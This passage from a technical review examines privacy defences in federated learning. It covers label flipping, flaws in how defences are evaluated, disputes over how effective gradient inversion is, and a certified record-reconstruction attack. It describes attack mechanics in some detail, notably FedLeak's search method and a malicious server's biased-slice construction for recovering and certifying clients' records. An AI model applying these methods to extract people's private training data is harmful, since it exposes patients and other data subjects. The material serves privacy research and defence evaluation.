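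An attacker who suspects flipped labels can track the loss for every possible label. If a hospital flipped the label on a healthy scan, its model might become increasingly confident that the scan shows a tumour, while other hospitals' models would probably classify it as healthy. The most likely explanation would be that the hospital trained on the scan with the wrong label. *United We Defend* notes that outliers are more vulnerable to membership inference, and a flipped label can turn an ordinary record into an outlier.

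Softening a label may have the opposite effect, because it discourages the model from becoming too confident about any one record. Swapping two whole classes would not make individual records unusual, but an attacker who worked out the swap could track the loss for the swapped label. Label differential privacy limits what others can learn about a record's label, but it does not guarantee to hide whether the record was in the training data.

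This risk mainly concerns horizontal federated learning. In the vertical setting, the parties already know which customers they share.

Neither *United We Defend* nor *Find a Scapegoat* tested a party that flips its own labels. Such a test would need to follow every possible label and report results separately for flipped and unflipped records. With ten classes and ε = 3, randomised response flips only about 31% of labels, so an average over all records could hide a serious risk to the flipped ones.

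## How the defences were tested

The result of a privacy test depends partly on which records are averaged over. The attacker's knowledge, the batch size and the stage of training can also matter as much as the defence itself. In the table, an attacker "adapts" if its attack accounts for how the defence works.

| Defence | Attacker | Adapts? | What it has besides the update | What it attacks | Measure |
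|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoAE | Passive party | No | Nothing, or 40 labelled images | Gradients from batches of 2,048, or the trained local model | Labels recovered |
| Flipped gradients in split learning | Passive party | Yes | The active party's part of the network | One gradient per example | AUC |
| InstaHide (2021 test) | Server | Yes | Labels, batch statistics, blending weights | Batches of 1 to 32, one step each, over 20 passes | LPIPS, average and best |
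| FedDef | Observer of the gradient | No | Nothing | One record, one step, untrained model | Labels recovered, error per feature |
| Refiner | Server, honest or malicious | In one weak test | A trained generator in one attack | One image, one step, early in training | PSNR, LPIPS |
| SpooFL | Server or eavesdropper | No | Nothing, and it may not know the task | Updates after several local steps | SSIM, PSNR, PLC |
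| Aegis | Malicious server | No | Rough distribution of the data | 64 real and 2,048 generated images, at least two steps, mostly first round | Share of images with PSNR above 18 |
| MixNN | Server that alters the model | No | Data from four fifths of users, with the attribute | Local updates over four or five rounds | Attributes guessed correctly |
| Pruning, signs, noise (Wu, Chen and colleagues) | Server | Yes | 5,000 or 50,000 similar images | One to four images, one step | Average pixel error |
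| Pruning, quantisation, noise (Yue and colleagues) | Server | Yes | Public photographs | 16 images, five steps, early in training | LPIPS |
| CENSOR | Server | In one weak test | A trained generator | One image, one step, untrained model | PSNR |
| CoFedMID | Server | In one test | The records in question, and who belongs to the coalition | Full local training over 100 rounds | AUC, members found at 0.1% false positives |

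The tests of FedDef, Refiner and CENSOR used attacks on a single example, after one training step, on an untrained or barely trained model. Gradient inversion works best under these conditions, but they aren't typical of real training. *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed applied studies and software libraries and found typical batch sizes of 16 to 64, with either one training step or one pass through a party's data before each update.

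A setting that favours the attacker makes for a demanding test, because a defence that stops an attack there will probably stop the same attack in other settings. It may not stop a different attack, however, and none of these three defences was tested against a strong adaptive attack.

### What average similarity misses

Most tests of image defences report an average PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS. If a defence keeps 99 reconstructions at a PSNR of 8 decibels but the hundredth is almost perfect at 60, the average is 8.5, which looks like complete protection. The average SSIM for Aegis similarly hid some almost perfect reconstructions. Researchers can avoid this by also reporting the best reconstruction, as Huang, Gupta and colleagues did, or the share of images above a threshold.

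Researchers disagree on when a reconstructed image counts as private. Refiner's designers set the threshold at below 15 decibels. In *SoK*, a review of research on gradient leakage, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) treat images with an LPIPS above 0.1 as unrecognisable. In the hardest undefended test by Fan and colleagues, reconstructions averaged about 13.6 decibels and an LPIPS of 0.34, which would be private by both standards. Yet three volunteers judged that 20.4% of them overlapped strongly in content with the originals. The images that Huang, Gupta and colleagues could still recognise after pruning also scored well above 0.1. A cut-off of 0.1 therefore seems far too strict for calling an attack successful.

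A similarity score can also overstate a leak. When Du and colleagues attacked photographs of clocks, they recovered the outline of the clock but not the time. In other pictures they recovered the background but not the numbers or text. If the time or the text is the private part, it stays hidden even when the similarity score is fairly good.

Image similarity also doesn't measure label leakage. An attacker who recovers only a blurred scan can still infer the correct diagnosis. Fan and colleagues inferred every label in ImageNet batches of 32 and 92.2% of labels in batches of 128.

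Decoys make the scores even harder to interpret. If the real photograph shows a truck and SpooFL's decoy shows a mobile home, an attacker who recovers the decoy will score badly on SSIM, whatever else the update reveals. The low score confirms only that the attacker recovered a decoy. A test of whether the real photographs are safe has to measure what the attacker can learn about them, such as which ones the party used to prepare its decoys.

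### Three faults in common practice

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined how researchers test defences against membership inference. They found that most tests average privacy leakage over the whole dataset, use attacks that are weak or not adapted to the defence, and compare the defence with a poor version of differential privacy.

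To show how averages can mislead, they imagine a "defence" that publishes one person's membership and protects everyone else. The share of members an attacker finds can then exceed the attacker's false-positive rate by at most 1/N, where N is the number of records tested. With 50,000 records, that is 0.002 percentage points, so the defence easily passes a test based on averages even though it gives one person no protection. Adding more records makes it look even better.

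Real data are uneven in the same way. Aerni and colleagues measured the risk to each image in CIFAR-10's training set using 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the images. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack detected 4% of members across the whole dataset, but it detected the most exposed image's membership 99.9% of the time. The tests of CoFedMID used the same false-positive rate, which is better than relying on AUC, but they also measured detection across the whole dataset and could have missed an image this exposed.

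Few researchers can train 20,000 models for every defence. The paper's smaller-scale method trains 64 models, adding to each one's training data a random half of 500 "canaries", records chosen to be as exposed as the most exposed real ones. For ordinary training, images with random wrong labels work well as canaries. A model that has memorised such an image confidently predicts the wrong label, while a model trained without it usually doesn't. An honest party that flips labels at random therefore turns some of its own records into canaries.

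The method revealed between 2 and more than 50 times as much leakage across five defences as a test on ordinary images did. One of the five, data-free knowledge distillation, resembles the use of decoys. A "teacher" model learns from the private images, a generator makes synthetic images to suit the teacher, and a "student" model learns only from the synthetic images and the teacher's soft labels. Some earlier papers had argued that this protects privacy because the synthetic images look unlike the private ones. It seemed to be one of the most private defences in the ordinary test, but with canaries the attacker found 72.2% of members, the second-worst result of the five.

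SpooFL works differently, but it also fits synthetic images to the behaviour of a model trained on private images. The distillation result shows that this kind of transfer can preserve private information even when it isn't visible in any image.

A defence called HAMP illustrates the second fault, an attack badly suited to the defence. HAMP randomises the model's confidence scores but keeps the classes in the right order. The standard attack, LiRA, compares a model's confidence on a record with that of shadow models trained with and without the record. LiRA found only 2.1% of members under HAMP. Aerni and colleagues instead checked whether the model still classified 18 shifted or mirrored copies of each image correctly. This attack ignores the confidence scores and found almost three times as many members.

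To address the third fault, they tuned DP-SGD until its accuracy was comparable to the other defences'. One version reached at least 88% on CIFAR-10 and another 91%. The formal guarantee is meaningless at those settings, with ε above 3,000 and 100 million respectively. Even so, every other defence of similar accuracy exposed at least 5.5 times as many canaries as the 91% version. Two defences reached 92–93% but leaked much more, and DP-SGD also failed to give reasonable privacy when tuned to about 92%.

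Deceptive defences have rarely been compared with noise-based defences at equal accuracy. The CoFedMID paper compares its defence with differentially private training that lost four times as much accuracy. A fairer comparison would have used less noise, so that both models were equally accurate when attacked. SpooFL's test on STL-10 came close to this by chance, and the decoys had no clear advantage over Gaussian noise at the same accuracy.

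The DP-SGD result may not carry over to federated learning, because Aerni and colleagues let the attacker see only the finished model. A federated learning server receives an update in every round, so noise too weak for a formal guarantee may hide much less from it than from their attacker.

### How dangerous is gradient inversion in practice?

The value of these defences also depends on whether the attacks would work without them. In a systematisation that appeared at USENIX Security 2025, Du and colleagues call gradient inversion "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". Valadi and colleagues consider it improbable against modern image models. But Fan and colleagues, also at USENIX Security 2025, presented FedLeak, an attack that they say reconstructs private images in realistic settings. All three studies assume an honest-but-curious server that sees each party's update.

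| | Du and colleagues | Valadi and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Existing attacks, some with a generator | Cosine-distance inversion with normalisation statistics | FedLeak |
| Batch size | 1 to 100 | Mostly 1 | 16 to 64 |
| Local steps | 1 to 10 | 1 | 1 to 12 |
| Stage | First 100 rounds | Mostly trained models | Rounds 0 to 10,000 |
| Labels | Known or inferred first | Known | Inferred from the gradient |
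| Success | LPIPS below 0.1, or PSNR | SSIM and visual inspection | PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and volunteers |

Du and colleagues found that attacks fail after a few local steps. With four CIFAR-10 images, the LPIPS of one attack rose from 0.02 after one step to 0.12 after two and 0.25 after eight. After several steps, the update is a sum of gradients from different versions of the model, but the attack treats it as a single gradient. Attacks also did worse with larger images, larger batches and models at later stages of training. With one common network, PSNR stayed below 10 after about 15 rounds.

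Valadi and colleagues tested their attack on a single ImageNet photograph whose label the attacker knew. The attack recovered recognisable structure from only one of five modern networks, Swin-T, and adding a second photograph to the batch reduced the result almost entirely to noise. A standard ResNet-18 resisted the attack when batch normalisation used the statistics of the current batch, as it normally does in training, but leaked when batch normalisation used fixed averages.

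FedLeak changes the attacker's search to compare only the largest half of the gradient's entries and to check the slope slightly further ahead before each step, so that it doesn't overshoot. On CIFAR-10 batches of 32, matching that half gave a PSNR of 21.3, while matching all the entries gave 15.1. This is a problem for pruning as a defence, because pruning keeps the large entries that the attack relies on most.

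With one local step and batches of 16, FedLeak reached 20.1 decibels on ImageNet and 18.4 on microscope images of lung and colon tissue. With 12 steps, the tissue result fell to 13.6, and volunteers recognised a fifth of the images. The researchers paired each original with its closest reconstruction, which might have inflated that share, but the same procedure gave only 0.35% for Yue and colleagues' attack. Tissue samples can also look alike without identifying a patient.

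The results on local steps conflict less than the conclusions do. Du and colleagues would count FedLeak's LPIPS of 0.34 after 12 steps as a clear failure. Fan and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.0001, low enough for the one-batch approximation by Xu, Hong and colleagues to work well. A higher rate might have weakened the attack.

The disagreement about later rounds is more substantial. Du and colleagues say that attacks work only early in training, while Fan and colleagues saw little change after the first several rounds. FedLeak may be a stronger attack than those in the systematisation. The starting models also differed, since most FedLeak tests began with pre-trained weights.

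They also reached different conclusions about simple defences. Du and colleagues report that rounding gradients to two bits stopped the attacks on a ResNet-18 and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 by at most 5%. With one local step, Fan and colleagues could push FedLeak below 10 decibels only with quantisation that reduced the model's accuracy to 10%. But they tested four bits and one bit, not two, so the claims do not directly contradict each other.

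The papers disagree most about why attacks fail. Fan and colleagues attribute the failures to the search. On a small fully connected network, an older attack stopped at a distance of 0.15 to 0.2 from the true gradient, although a visibly noisy copy of the real image came within 0.1. The attack had therefore failed to match the gradient, rather than matching it with a false image. They argue that the solution is probably unique, because a network usually has far more parameters than a batch has pixels.

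That argument does not cover their own hardest test, in which twelve batches of 16 tissue images contain about 29 million pixel values but the network has only about 5 million parameters. Du and colleagues proved that when the data have more values than the model has parameters, some other input must produce the same gradient. FedLeak then has to rely partly on favouring smooth, natural-looking images.

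Valadi and colleagues attribute the attack's failure to the gradient itself. They mixed random noise with the real image in changing proportions and checked whether a small step towards the image improved the gradient match more than any of ten random steps of the same size. For three object detectors in normal training, at least one random step did better 88–97% of the time, so the gradient gives an attacker who starts from noise almost no guidance. For ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images, the step towards the real image usually did best, yet the attack still failed unless it started close to that image. They take this to mean that many images fit the gradient about equally well.

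A better search might still succeed where theirs failed. They did not try FedLeak, which reached 15.6 decibels with a vision transformer and batches of 32 tissue images. Their own attack recovered only noise from one ImageNet photograph with ViT-B/16, but the data differ too much to show whether a better search would have worked. How the parties normalised their batches could also explain part of the gap, but this is not among the eight factors in Fan and colleagues' test protocol.

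FedLeak is the more relevant evidence for a hospital that trains a small convolutional network and sends an update after every step. Valadi and colleagues exclude common medical setups with small networks and low-resolution images from their conclusion, and they tested only one target image per setting. The risk looks much lower for a large modern network, and lower still if the server receives only the sum of several parties' updates. FedLeak stopped working once secure aggregation combined the updates of three parties.

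A blurred reconstruction is evidence for a defence only if the same attack succeeds on an undefended update under the same conditions.

### An attack that checks its own results

An attacker normally has no original to compare with, so it cannot calculate PSNR or be sure that a reconstruction is right. The problem is worse with tables of numbers, where a false record can look as plausible as a real one. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that certifies its own reconstructions.

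The attack needs a malicious server and a fully connected network with ReLU. The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights w but a different bias b, so each neuron responds only to records for which w · x + b is above zero. Neighbouring neurons divide the data into slices, much like the brightness bins in Robbing the Fed. The server rescales and subtracts their gradients to get the sum of the records in one slice, each multiplied by an unknown number. If the slice holds a single record, the server can work out that number from the bias gradients and divide by it to recover the record exactly.

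To check that a record really is alone, the server cuts the slice into narrower ones in the next round and changes the last layer's weights, which changes the unknown numbers. Suppose a slice contains the records (1, 0) and (0, 1), multiplied by 2 and 3 in the first round. The server sees (2, 3). In the next round the multipliers are 4 and 5, and there are two possibilities:

- The narrower slices separate the records, so the server sees (4, 0) and (0, 5). It can rebuild the earlier result as 0.5 · (4, 0) + 0.6 · (0, 5), which certifies that each slice holds one record.
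- Both records are still in one slice, so the server sees (4, 5). No multiple of this equals (2, 3), so it keeps cutting.

Diana and colleagues proved that the check is correct with probability 1 if the records in a slice are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. On 2,048 census records, the attack recovered every record within 11 rounds and had certified them all by the twelfth. An earlier attack had recovered about 1,000 records correctly after four rounds, but had also produced about 430 false ones that it could not identify as false.

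The guarantee holds only if each party computes one gradient on all its data. If a party takes several local steps, the boundaries between slices shift and the check produces errors. When a party with 1,024 records made five passes in batches of 128, the server recovered about 259 correct records and 27 false ones. A party could also notice that every neuron in the first layer has the same weights.

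Diana and colleagues did not test decoys, but their proof suggests that a party training on a fixed set of them, as in SpooFL, would pass the check. The certificate establishes that the same single input was in the slice in both rounds, not that the input describes a real person. The server would therefore have more reason than before to believe that the decoys were real data.

A decoy that changes between rounds should not get a certificate. FedDef creates a new pseudo record at every training step, so the server would recover false records but get no certificate for them, because it could not rebuild the old result from the new ones.

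Changing the decoys between rounds could expose real data that stay in the batch, as they do with concealed samples. Once a real image was alone in a slice, it would pass the check round after round, while the concealed samples around it would fail if the party recomputed them for each update. The server could then use the certificate to tell the real images from the fake ones.

Fixed decoys would avoid that problem but would not protect the real images beside them. If a hospital used Aegis with a fully connected network and sent one gradient per round, the server could keep cutting until it had separate, certified copies of the real and generated scans. The hospital's privacy would then depend on whether anyone could tell the real scans from the generated ones.

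Fake labels would also pass. The attack also recovers the label the party used in training, so if a party had permanently flipped a patient's label, the server would get a certified copy of the patient's real features with a false diagnosis.
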